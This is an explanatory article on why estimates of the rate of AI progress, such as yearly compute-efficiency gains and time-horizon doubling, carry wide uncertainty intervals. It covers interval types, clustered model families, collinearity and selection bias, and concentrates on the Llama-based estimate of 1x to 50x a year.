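# How uncertain estimates of the rate of AI progress are, and why a few model families make the intervals so wide

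## How a rate of AI progress is measured and what its interval means

Researchers estimate the rate of AI progress, or how fast AI systems improve, by fitting trends to past models. One common estimate measures how much less computing a developer needs each year to train a model of the same ability. Another measures how quickly the length of tasks AI can handle increases. Forecasts and policy arguments rely on both estimates, which usually come with an interval showing their uncertainty.

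Some of those intervals are very wide. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the computing needed to reach a fixed ability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from 1× to 50×. At 1×, training methods have not improved. At 50×, a training run that cost $100 million would cost $2 million a year later if the price of computing stayed the same. Both ends of the range come from the same dataset and method.

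### What goes into a rate

According to an essay from the research group Epoch AI, an estimate of this kind requires knowing when each model came out, how much computing went into it, and how capable it is. Only the release date is easy to find.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a model's final training run. The largest runs now take more than 10^26, though most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on figures the company had just disclosed. Developers often keep the number private, so outsiders have to estimate it. Some small models learn from the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and the larger model's compute is not counted. The figure therefore understates the compute needed to produce these small models, which is why Ho and colleagues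 dropped them from their main analysis.

Capability is harder still. A single benchmark, meaning a standard test for AI models, makes a poor long-run ruler, because within a few years or even months the best models get nearly everything right. Ho and colleagues therefore combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method resembles comparing pupils who sat different exams: as long as enough pupils sat more than one, the exams' difficulty and the pupils' ability can go on one scale. The predicted result of a model on a benchmark is

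result = σ(α · (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply results rise as the gap between them grows, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. The fitted value of C is the model's capability score. Its unit has no natural meaning, but GPT-4 (in its March 2023 version) scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so one unit is roughly the distance between those two.

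Other measures of progress can give different results. Developers track pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model compresses text before later training teaches it to solve problems. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and remarked that labs rarely share such data. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, so measuring by loss would show almost no progress between them. Yet GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled form of the capability score, IT之家 reported.

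Even with good data a difficulty remains. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a rising score could be the work of either. Model families offer a way around this. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that share one training recipe, meaning the same algorithms and data; Meta's Llama 3.1 models are an example. Within a family the recipe stays put while compute varies, so the rise in score from the small models to the large ones shows what compute alone buys. In symbols,

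score = k · ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the compute slope, the rise in score for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, and b is the quality of the recipe. A better recipe raises the whole line. The horizontal distance between the old and new lines measures how much less compute is needed to reach the same score. A flatter line makes this distance longer for the same rise.

The scale is logarithmic because training runs differ in size by factors of thousands or millions, and an ordinary axis would crowd all but the largest into one corner. On a logarithmic axis, every tenfold increase covers the same distance, so anything that grows by the same factor each year forms a straight line with a single slope to estimate. Errors are also expressed as factors. If an estimate of 6× could be off by a factor of three in either direction, its interval runs from 2× to 18×, which is symmetric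 around 6× on a logarithmic scale but not on an ordinary one.

### Two rates and their conversion

The compute-efficiency gain is the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls in a year. At 3×, a result that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP takes 3 × 10^24 a year later. Many papers call this algorithmic progress. The Epoch AI essay uses "software progress" instead, because much of the gain may come from better data.

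The other rate is how fast the time horizon grows. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The prediction comes from a curve fitted to the model's successes and failures. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that the Berkeley non-profit METR updates as it tests new models, lists GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The AI usually works several times faster than people do on these tasks. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so researchers express the trend as a doubling time in months.

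The compute-efficiency gain is meant to isolate improvements in the training recipe, whereas growth in the time horizon reflects everything that made newer models better, including larger training runs. So a time horizon that triples in a year is not evidence that the compute-efficiency gain is 3×.

Either rate can appear as a time or as a yearly factor. A year contains 12 ÷ (months) halvings or doublings, so

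yearly factor = 2^(12/months)

| Halving or doubling time | Yearly factor | If compute is halving: share still needed after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 22 months | 1.5× | 69% |
| 12 months | 2× | 50% |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 35% |
| 4 months | 8× | 12.5% |
| 2 months | 64× | 1.6% |

A halving time of T months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(12/T), so the factor is very sensitive to small changes when T is short. Shortening the halving time from 22 months to 21 barely changes the factor, but shortening it from 3 months to 2 raises the factor from 16× to 64×. A halving time of 8 months, give or take 6, therefore means a yearly factor anywhere from 1.8× to 64×, although the uncertainty sounds moderate in months. An interval of 2 to 22 months converts to 1.5× to 64×, the interval that Epoch AI lists for a 2024 estimate of 3× a year. A yearly factor of 1× has no halving time, because the compute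 needed never halves. Two studies can look very different in precision merely because one reports months and the other reports factors.

### Kinds of interval

The standard error, the basic unit of statistical uncertainty, is roughly how far an estimate would typically stray by chance if someone collected the data afresh many times. Ho and colleagues estimate that the scores of the best models rise by 0.55 units a year, with a standard error of about 0.06, judging by the width of their interval.

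That interval, 0.45 to 0.67, is a 95% confidence interval and extends about two standard errors to each side of the estimate. If the assumptions behind them hold, intervals made this way would cover the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Saying there is a 95% chance that the true value lies in this particular interval would also require a view of which values were plausible before the data came in.

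A credible interval expresses someone's probability that the true value lies within it. The Epoch AI essay gives a best guess of 10× a year for the compute-efficiency gain, with an 80% credible interval of 2× to 50×, and admits that the answer might change from day to day. The similar-looking range of 1× to 50× has no single percentage attached to it, because it runs from the bottom of one model family's 95% confidence interval to the top of another's.

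A prediction interval is a range for a future observation, such as the next model's score, and is wider than the interval for the trend. Suppose a trend line predicts that next year's best model will score 3.2, give or take 0.1, and single models typically score 0.15 above or below the line. A 95% prediction interval for that model's score is then about 3.2, give or take 0.3. More data would reduce the uncertainty in the line but not the scatter of models around it.

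The bootstrap produces an interval without a formula. From a list of 12 models, a computer draws 12 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others drop out, and refits the trend. It repeats this perhaps a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the estimates serves as the interval. Ho and colleagues used a closely related method, refitting the trend 100 times with a random set of benchmarks left out each time, and 95% of the slopes fell between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year.

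Any of these intervals can also be conditional, meaning that it treats some other estimated quantity as exactly known. Published time horizons rely on measurements of how long people need for each task, and METR's analysis takes those times as given. When ErnestScribbler (2026) let the human times vary as well, in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the intervals for individual models widened by 14%. The omitted uncertainty was minor in this case, but readers can't tell from a conditional interval alone how much uncertainty it leaves out.

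### Why 12 models are not 12 observations

The range of 1× to 50× is based on 12 models, four in each of three families. Most textbook formulas assume independent observations, where knowing that one is unusually high doesn't help predict the next. Models in a family are not independent, because they share data, algorithms and developers. If the data happened to suit the benchmarks, all four scores would shift together. Statisticians call such observations clustered.

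By a standard formula for a simple average, 12 models in families of four provide as much information as 12 ÷ (1 + 3r) independent models, where r is the correlation between members of the same family. That is about five models if r is 0.5 and just over three if r is 0.9.

The compute slope is a more extreme case, because what matters is how much it differs between recipes. A fifth or sixth Llama 3.1 model would help to estimate the slope for Llama 3.1 but would add nothing about how other recipes behave. There are only three observations of how the slope varies between recipes. The standard 95% interval for an average of three values extends about 2.5 standard deviations to each side, compared with about 0.6 for 12 independent values with the same spread. Having fewer values to average makes the interval twice as wide, and having fewer values from which to estimate the spread nearly doubles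 it again.

A bootstrap that redraws the 12 models one at a time hides the uncertainty that comes from having only three families, because it treats the models as independent and usually draws from every family. Redrawing whole families is safer, but three families allow only ten distinct combinations, however many times this is repeated, and one draw in nine consists of the same family three times.

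Time-horizon data have the same structure. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe METR's 228 tasks as falling into 79 families whose members behave alike, and they call the usual fit's assumption of independence "certainly wrong". They add that the fitted curves may still be sound. METR gives large families less weight to limit the effect of this dependence, and the problem is also much milder with 79 clusters than with three.

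### Noise, fitted parameters and wrong models

Noise in the data is the most familiar source of error. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left too few failures to set an upper limit on its ability, so adding harder tasks would narrow the interval.

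An analyst estimates the compute slope from a few model families, then uses it to work out the quality of the recipe behind every other model. If the slope is too low, the estimated saving in compute is too high for all of those models, and adding more models at the second step does not cancel the error. The interval can account for this error only if the analyst carries the slope's uncertainty through the calculation.

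An interval cannot account for error from a wrong model, because its calculation assumes that the model is right. METR's usual fit, for instance, assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed a curve instead, the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

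Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do. If so, a statement that progress has doubled in speed has no firm meaning. In principle, this problem affects the compute-efficiency gain less, because the gain compares the compute of two equally capable models, and a ranking is enough to establish that they are equal. In practice, closely matched pairs are scarce, so researchers use a fitted line to adjust for differences in capability, and the line depends on the units. This method also assumes that a better training recipe saves the same share of compute at every scale. If the share is larger for large models than for small ones, there is no single yearly factor to estimate, and Ho and colleagues did not have the data to check.

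Outsiders cannot detect some of these errors in the data they have. Stronger human testers may have been given the harder tasks, which would make the recorded times for long tasks too short and could make the doubling time wrong. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data that would settle it.

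## Estimates from published training results, 2020 to 2024

Early estimates of the compute-efficiency gain came from image recognition, where one benchmark had been used long enough to show a trend. Researchers then applied a similar method to language models and found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months. These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Later work has questioned both the size of the gains and the method, and the interval on the best-known estimate is now much wider than when the estimate was first published.

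### One threshold, 2020

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained about 15 neural network designs, mostly from open-source code, and counted the operations each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach that accuracy. The compute required had halved every 16 months on average, an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have given an 11× improvement in computer chips.

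The method needs no compute slope because every model reaches the same score, but it depends on details of the experiment. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images. If its developers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated 30× instead of 44×, although this would only have lowered the yearly factor from 1.7× to 1.6×.

The training schedule mattered more. The standard schedule cut the learning rate, which sets how much a network changes at each step, by a factor of ten after 30 passes. Many of the newer models matched AlexNet in the 31st pass, right after the cut. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule for every model except AlexNet, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four with no meaningful change in final accuracy. Dividing 44× by four would give 11×, or 1.4× a year.

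The headline figure has no interval and is based on just six models, AlexNet and the five that successively took the efficiency record. The figure also covers only one task. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 model matched a 2014 model with 61× less training compute, a reduction of almost 4× a year.

### The choice of threshold

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, pointed out that the answer also depends on the accuracy a researcher picks as the target. When the target is easy, an old design can reach it with a bit more compute, so the newer designs save little. When the target is hard, an old design might need an almost unlimited amount, so the saving looks enormous. They illustrated this with ImageNet, this time counting only a model's first guess:

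| Target accuracy | Halving time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000× |

The halving time varies about tenfold. The yearly factors vary far more, and the last one is absurd as a description of progress. It mostly reflects the fact that the older designs could barely reach 88%.

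Erdil and Besiroglu therefore fitted a curve to about a hundred published image models, using all their accuracies at once. The curve relates accuracy to training compute, the number of training images and the year of publication. If accuracy rises by a certain amount each year with compute held fixed, and by a certain amount with more compute in the same year, the ratio of the two gives the rate of progress:

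halving time in years = ln 2 × (effect of compute) ÷ (effect of a year)

The two fitted effects were 0.154 and 0.159, which give about eight months. Averaging over bootstrap refits gave 8.95 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months, usually rounded to 4 to 25. This is equivalent to 2.5× per year, with an interval of 1.4× to 10×.

With so little data, quite different combinations of effects fitted almost equally well, and in 2% to 5% of the refits the estimate jumped from one combination to another. These jumps were frequent enough to distort a 95% interval, which leaves out only the most extreme 5% of estimates. Erdil and Besiroglu stopped them by assuming in advance that most of the effects were probably small, so the published interval partly reflects this assumption. They also assumed a constant rate of progress because they had too few models to estimate a separate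 rate for each year, and they warned readers not to treat the constant rate as a finding.

### Over 200 language models in one equation

Both researchers then joined a larger team that applied the method to language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The team collected more than 400 models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models itself. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and 231 of them had all the information the analysis needed. The benchmarks were three standard bodies of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. On each, a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss measures how bad its predictions are.

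The starting point was a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of data it learned from. Ho and colleagues added the passage of time:

L = E + A · N^(−α) · e^(−α_year · t) + B · D^(−β) · e^(−β_year · t)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | the model's loss |
| N, D | the number of parameters (adjustable values in the network) and the number of tokens in the training data |
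| t | years since a reference date |
| E | the loss that would remain even with unlimited size and data |
| A, B | how much loss comes from limited size and from limited data at the reference date |
| α, β | how quickly the loss falls as N or D grows |
| α_year, β_year | how quickly the loss falls each year with N and D held fixed |

The data were not enough to estimate E precisely, so the team set it to zero in the main fits. They checked that including E made little difference to the halving time.

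The last two rows contain the rate of progress. Suppose better methods reduce the data term by some percentage in a year. More data would have reduced it too, so the improvement is worth a certain amount of extra data. In the formula, a year of progress multiplies the effective amount of data by e^(β_year/β), and the effective number of parameters by e^(α_year/α). Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two exponents add up:

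yearly growth rate = α_year/α + β_year/β

halving time in months = 8.3 ÷ yearly growth rate

The preprint's fitted values were 0.004 and 0.068 for parameters, and 0.036 and 0.040 for data. Dividing the first value in each pair by the second and adding the results gives a growth rate of 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96 per year, or a halving time of 8.7 months. The median halving time over the bootstrap refits was 8.4 months.

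Almost all of the progress in this calculation comes from more efficient use of data rather than parameters, but the evidence for that split is weak. Neither yearly effect was statistically significant. When a refit made one of them larger, it usually made the other smaller, so the total was more stable than its parts. Anson Ho wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that with small changes to the fitting procedure, most of the gains sometimes came from parameters instead.

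The equation above was one of 15 that the team tried. Some versions let progress act only through data or only through parameters. Others gave each benchmark its own rate, or let α and β change over time. The team tried each version with six settings for how strongly to shrink uncertain effects towards zero, making 90 specifications. To compare them, the team left out each model in turn, fitted the equation to the rest, and predicted the missing model's loss.

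The preferred specification, which had separate values of A and B for each benchmark but a single rate of progress, had an average squared error of 0.0486. The lowest error was 0.0485, from a specification with two more parameters and a separate rate for each benchmark. The versions with changing exponents did about as well. The data therefore gave little reason to choose between equations that describe progress in different ways.

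To calculate the interval, the team resampled the data 100 times and refitted the equation each time. The ends of a 95% interval therefore depend on the two or three most extreme results on each side. Models from the same paper also tend to resemble each other, and 14 came from a single paper, so the main analysis kept at most three per paper. As a check, the team kept all the models and estimated the correlation between those from the same paper, which was about 0.45. In the later, published version of the study, this check gave a halving time of 4.5 months instead of 6.1.

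The choice of how to count repeated text mattered more. Many early models read the same text repeatedly, and D can include that text once or every time it was read. Counting it every time shortened the halving time in the published version from 6.1 months to 3.0, which means 16× a year instead of 4×. The team preferred to count it once because rereading brings diminishing returns.

Halving the compute needed every seven and a half months for nine years would reduce it by a factor of about 22,000. Ho and colleagues warned that they had not seen even a 10,000× reduction anywhere in their data. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations of the period in small models and could account for a reduction of less than 100×. They attribute most of the rest to innovations that reduce compute more at larger scales.

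### How the interval widened

In their March 2024 preprint, Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of about 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Later that year they published a revised version at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The estimate was still 8 months, but the 90% confidence interval was 2 to 22 months. All else equal, the lower confidence level should have made the interval narrower.

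The main reason for the change is that the two headlines report different things. The first interval came from the preferred specification alone. The second came from pooling the estimates of many specifications, so it also includes the disagreement between them. Both versions of the study contain both kinds of interval:

| Halving time in months | Preprint, 95% | NeurIPS version, 95% | NeurIPS version, 90% |
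|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred specification | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) |
| Pooled specifications | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) |

The preprint's pooled interval was about 1.6 times as wide as the interval for its preferred specification, and it widened further when the team changed the pooling method for the NeurIPS version. The preprint pooled the ten specifications that predicted best, and several of these could be the same equation with a different setting. The NeurIPS version included each equation once, with its best setting, to better represent the disagreement between equations.

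The team had also rechecked the data and corrected errors, which probably explains most of the change in the top row, where no pooling is involved. The fitted value of β fell from 0.040 to 0.030. Because the growth rate is calculated by dividing by β, this small change accounts for most of the drop from 8.4 months to 6.1.

In the main text of the NeurIPS version, the team call the interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months a 95% interval, but in the abstract and an appendix they call it a 90% interval. A footnote gives a wider interval, 0.9 to 24.6 months, for the same pooled estimate. The footnote also gives a range for the preferred specification, which nearly matches one that the team elsewhere define as the middle 95% of refits. The footnote's intervals are therefore the 95% ones, and 1.7 to 22.5 months is a 90% interval.

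The same mistake recurs in the table at the end of the 2026 essay, where Epoch AI labels 1.5× to 64× a year as a 95% interval. That range comes from the rounded interval of 2 to 22 months, so it should be labeled 90%. Rounding 1.7 months up to 2 also lowers the top of the range from 133× a year to 64×. The actual 95% interval, 0.9 to 24.6 months, converts to a range of 1.4× to about 10,000× a year.

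Ho and colleagues wrote that they were sceptical of the shortest halving times, which produce the top of that range, and included them for transparency. The bottom of the range stays between 1.4× and 1.8× a year across versions. The study is therefore stronger evidence that there was progress than that it was slower than, say, 50× a year. Epoch AI's summary page, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, still gave the narrowest version, a halving time of 5 to 14 months, in May 2026.

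### When time and compute rise together

Ho and colleagues blame part of the uncertainty on the fact that developers improved their methods and increased their compute at the same time. An invented example shows why this makes the two hard to separate. Suppose the best model each year uses ten times as much compute as the last and scores 6 points more:

| Year | Compute | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
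| 2 | 10 | 16 |
| 3 | 100 | 22 |

The 6 points could come from compute, from better methods, or from any mixture of the two. These three explanations all fit the data perfectly:

| Points from ten times the compute | Points from a year of better methods | Compute-efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.6× a year |
| 3 | 3 | 10× a year |
| 1 | 5 | 100,000× a year |

In the first row, matching one year of better methods takes about 1.6 times as much compute (10^(1/5)). In the last row, it takes 100,000 times as much (10^5). More models on the same path wouldn't narrow this range, because every combination of gains from methods and compute that adds up to 6 points would fit them equally well.

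A model that breaks the pattern helps. Suppose another developer releases a smaller model in year 3, with a compute of 10, and it scores 19. It is 3 points behind the larger model of the same year, so a tenfold increase in compute is worth 3 points and the gain is 10× a year. But if individual models can score a point higher or lower by luck, the small model might have scored 18 or 20. The same calculation would then give 3.2× for a score of 18 or 100× for a score of 20, so a one-point error in one model's score is enough to produce a wide interval.

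Statisticians call this problem collinearity. If r is the correlation between the release date and the logarithm of compute, the standard error of each effect is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be without the correlation. This factor is 2.3 when r is 0.9 and 7 when r is 0.99. Collinearity also explains why testing the equations on left-out models settled so little. A fit can predict those models' scores accurately while dividing the credit wrongly between time and compute, as long as the models follow the same relationship between release date and compute.

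The pattern is looser in the real data than in the example because developers trained models of very different sizes in the same year, but the data are still limited. When Ho and colleagues used only models that lacked the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, they had about half as many models, and the 90% interval for the halving time ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months. A negative halving time means the compute needed for a given result was rising.

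### Whitfill's objection

Comparing large and small models from the same year works only if their developers had equally good methods, or if any differences in method were unrelated to model size. In August 2025, Whitfill argued in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that neither is likely. In Ho and colleagues' equation, the quality of methods depends only on the date, as if every company and university had the same algorithms at any given time. In practice, some developers are ahead of others, and developers decide how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their algorithms are.

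To show the effect, Whitfill simplified the equation to a single input, data, and added a term for quality that the researcher cannot see:

ln L = ln B − β · ln D − β_year · t − β · ε

Here ε is how far a developer's algorithms are ahead of or behind the average for that date. The researcher doesn't know ε and fits the equation without it. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the estimated effect of data, β, includes some of the effect of those algorithms. This makes β too high and the estimated rate of progress, β_year/β, too low. If developers with better algorithms use less data, the estimated rate is too high.

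Whitfill finds both cases plausible. A company with strong engineers may have both the largest datasets and the best algorithms. But a company whose algorithms are well ahead can release the leading model while using less data than its rivals, and may see no reason to use more.

The size of the error follows from Whitfill's algebra. With a large sample, the fitted exponent approaches

β · (1 + s)

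where s is how much ε rises with each unit of ln D among models of the same date. Collecting more models does not shrink this error. The bootstrap does not reveal it either, because every redraw comes from developers who made the same kind of choices. The published intervals, wide as they are, leave it out completely.

Whitfill then ran simulations with the actual dataset sizes and dates from the study by Ho and colleagues. The true β was 0.37 and the true growth rate 0.45 a year, about half the rate the study had found for data. Each model's ε was random, with a standard deviation equal to half the average amount of progress since the reference date. Whitfill varied the correlation between ε and ln D from −1 to 1, ran 1,000 simulations for each value, and fitted the equation without ε each time.

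| Correlation between algorithm quality and data | Estimated growth rate | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.165 | 50 months |
| none (the true rate) | 0.45 | 18 months |
| −0.5 | 0.93 | 9 months |

The last row is close to the growth rate of 0.90 that the preprint's fitted values imply for data. A moderate negative correlation could therefore make progress look as fast as Ho and colleagues estimated, even if the true rate were half that. Whitfill warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, because they depend on how much algorithm quality varies between developers, which nobody has measured.

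The note also gives some evidence that the study overstated the growth rate. Researchers have estimated β at about 0.37 in experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithms fixed, whereas the preprint's value was 0.04. If the true value is 0.37 and nothing else changes, the study overstated the growth rate by a factor of about nine. A halving time of 8 months would become six years, or 1.12× a year. With the NeurIPS version's value of 0.030, the factor would be about twelve.

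Selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large. For the fitted exponent to fall from 0.37 to 0.04, s would have to be about −0.9. A developer with twice as much data as another in the same year would have to use it only about half as efficiently, so the extra data would barely improve its model. Ho and colleagues had noticed the gap and suggested a different cause. About 80% of their models with known compute fell in a range where the high and low exponents predict similar losses, which makes the exponents hard to tell apart. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate and accepts that the two sets of results could differ for many reasons.

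Ho responded in the February 2026 essay, calling the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and agreeing that the assumption of equal quality across developers was clearly false. But Ho still believes that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of several each year, because different approaches point to similar rates. One comparison is between two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025, which took about the same training compute. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and Ho calculates a gain of 2× to 5× a year from this.

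Agreement between the approaches is weaker support than it appears, because most of them also rely on published models whose developers chose how much compute to use. Whitfill expects nearly all such estimates to have this problem. The OpenAI comparison is less affected because the company and the amount of compute stay the same. However, converting the difference in test results into a yearly factor still requires estimating what extra compute would have achieved, and Ho bases that estimate on GPT models trained with different recipes.

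Whitfill suggests that researchers could get around the problem by running experiments in which they themselves assign the compute or the algorithms, or by looking for events that changed how much compute developers had without affecting their algorithms. A third option is to estimate the effect of compute within model families, as Ho and colleagues did in their 2025 study.

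## November 2025: a rate that rests on three Llama families

The 2024 study of language models could not cleanly separate the effect of compute from the effect of time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, addresses this by comparing models of different sizes within the same family. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama. One implies that the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of 4 each year, and another implies a factor of 20.

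### The capability score

In the S-shaped formula behind the capability score, each benchmark has its own α, which sets how sharply results rise with capability. If α is 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should get 73%, and one two units above it should get 88%. If α is 2, they should get 88% and 98%. A benchmark with a high α distinguishes well between models near its difficulty, but models far from that level all score close to 0% or 100%.

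Real benchmarks differ a lot in how much more capable a model must be to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same formula, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model needs about 13 extra points to make that gain on the ARC-AGI benchmark and about 35 on WeirdML, which is equally difficult.

A computer found the scores by adjusting every capability C, difficulty D and α until the predictions came as close as possible to the actual results. Many sets of values fit equally well, because adding 1 to every C and every D changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving every α. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. This choice of zero and unit doesn't affect the compute-efficiency gain, which depends only on the ratio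 between the compute slope and the yearly improvement in recipes, since doubling every score would double both.

The fit does not use release dates or training compute. The scores still rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, which the rest of the method requires.

A single score can't capture all of a model's strengths and weaknesses. Claude models do better than their scores predict on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Such differences would distort the compute slope if they were greater in a family's large models than in its small ones.

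The scores are also uncertain. Ho and colleagues drew error bars by moving a model's score until the overall fit became 5% worse, so the bars are not confidence intervals. Epoch AI's index now gives each model a 90% credible interval, and it has grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Better scores can only partly reduce the uncertainty in the rate, because few model families have known compute.

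### From scores to a yearly rate

To estimate the compute slope k, Ho and colleagues fitted a separate line to each family and averaged the three slopes, which gave 0.168.

They then calculated the recipe quality b for every other model with known compute by subtracting k · ln(training compute) from its score. This partly addresses Whitfill's objection to the 2024 study, because each model gets its own b, so the method does not assume that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date.

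Finally, the team fitted a line to b over time, using only frontier models, meaning those with the highest capability score yet at their release. Among these models b rose by 0.297 units a year, which the team call Δb. If b rises by Δb, the compute term can fall by the same amount without changing the score. The logarithm of compute then falls by Δb/k, which means that developers can divide the compute itself by

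yearly gain = exp(Δb/k) = exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9

or about 6×.

Suppose the best model's score rises by 0.55 units in a year while its training compute grows 4.5-fold. If k is 0.168, the extra compute accounts for 0.168 × ln 4.5 = 0.25 units. The remaining 0.30 units come from better methods and are equivalent to a 6-fold increase in compute. If k were 0.125, compute would account for only 0.19 units, and the remaining 0.36 would be equivalent to an 18-fold increase. A lower k raises the estimate because more of the improvement is attributed to methods and each unit of that improvement is equivalent to a larger increase in compute.

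### Why only Llama qualified

Fitting k within families avoids crediting compute with gains from better recipes, but few families are usable. Each needs models of several sizes, with a compute estimate and results on at least four benchmarks for every model. One explanation for the shortage, given in the comments on the LessWrong post *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, was that outsiders have little compute data for closed models, and that the companies behind them put much less effort into small ones. Epoch AI also tends to test frontier models first, so its results for small models are less complete. Excluding distilled models also ruled out Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

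That left the original Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. Meta released Llama 3.1 in only three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, according to the survey *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025). Two of the four Llama 3.1 models are therefore probably the same size, and a second model with nearly the same compute adds little information about the slope.

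Meta trained all three families, but most frontier models come from other companies, such as OpenAI. The calculation assumes that extra compute improves those companies' models as much as it improved Meta's. The spread between the three slopes may also understate how much k varies across the industry.

### What each family implies

Ho and colleagues also repeated the calculation with each family's own k in place of the average:

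| Family | k | Δb per year (95% interval) | Gain at the capability frontier | Gain at the frontier of algorithmic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 5× (2× to 10×) | 8× (6× to 10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 4× (1× to 10×) | 4× (3× to 6×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 20× (7× to 50×) | 30× (20× to 40×) |

The ends of the 1× to 50× range come from the fourth column, in the rows for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The team rounded these figures heavily. The bottom of the range was exp(0.05/0.20), or about 1.3×, before rounding, so even the lowest estimate implies a slight improvement in methods. Epoch AI later listed the range as 2× to 50×, which does not match either of the study's tables of families.

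The last column uses a different set of models, those that had the highest b yet when they were released. A small model that used little compute can belong to this frontier without setting a capability record. With the average k, the gain is about 9× a year, and the range across families is 3× to 40×. These figures call for caution partly because b depends on estimates of compute. If outsiders underestimate a model's compute, its b comes out too high, and it is more likely to count as a record.

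Llama 3.1 sets the high end of both ranges. Without it, the top of the first range would drop from 50× to about 14×, the unrounded upper limit for the original Llama. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of this family than of the other two because its slope is much lower and implies much faster progress than earlier studies found. Distilling the smaller models from the largest could have explained this, but as far as the team knew, Meta had not done so. They had no strong reason to exclude the family, so they kept it. Dropping it merely because its estimate looked too high would have made the range misleadingly narrow.

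*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on these models, offers a partial explanation. Meta used the 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller ones during post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. This would raise the small models' scores and flatten the line, much as distillation would. But Meta also trained the small models for much longer than was efficient for their size, to improve them without making them more expensive to run. That extra training adds a lot of compute for a modest rise in score, so it should have made the line steeper. It is unclear which effect was larger, but the models in the family were not all trained in exactly the same way.

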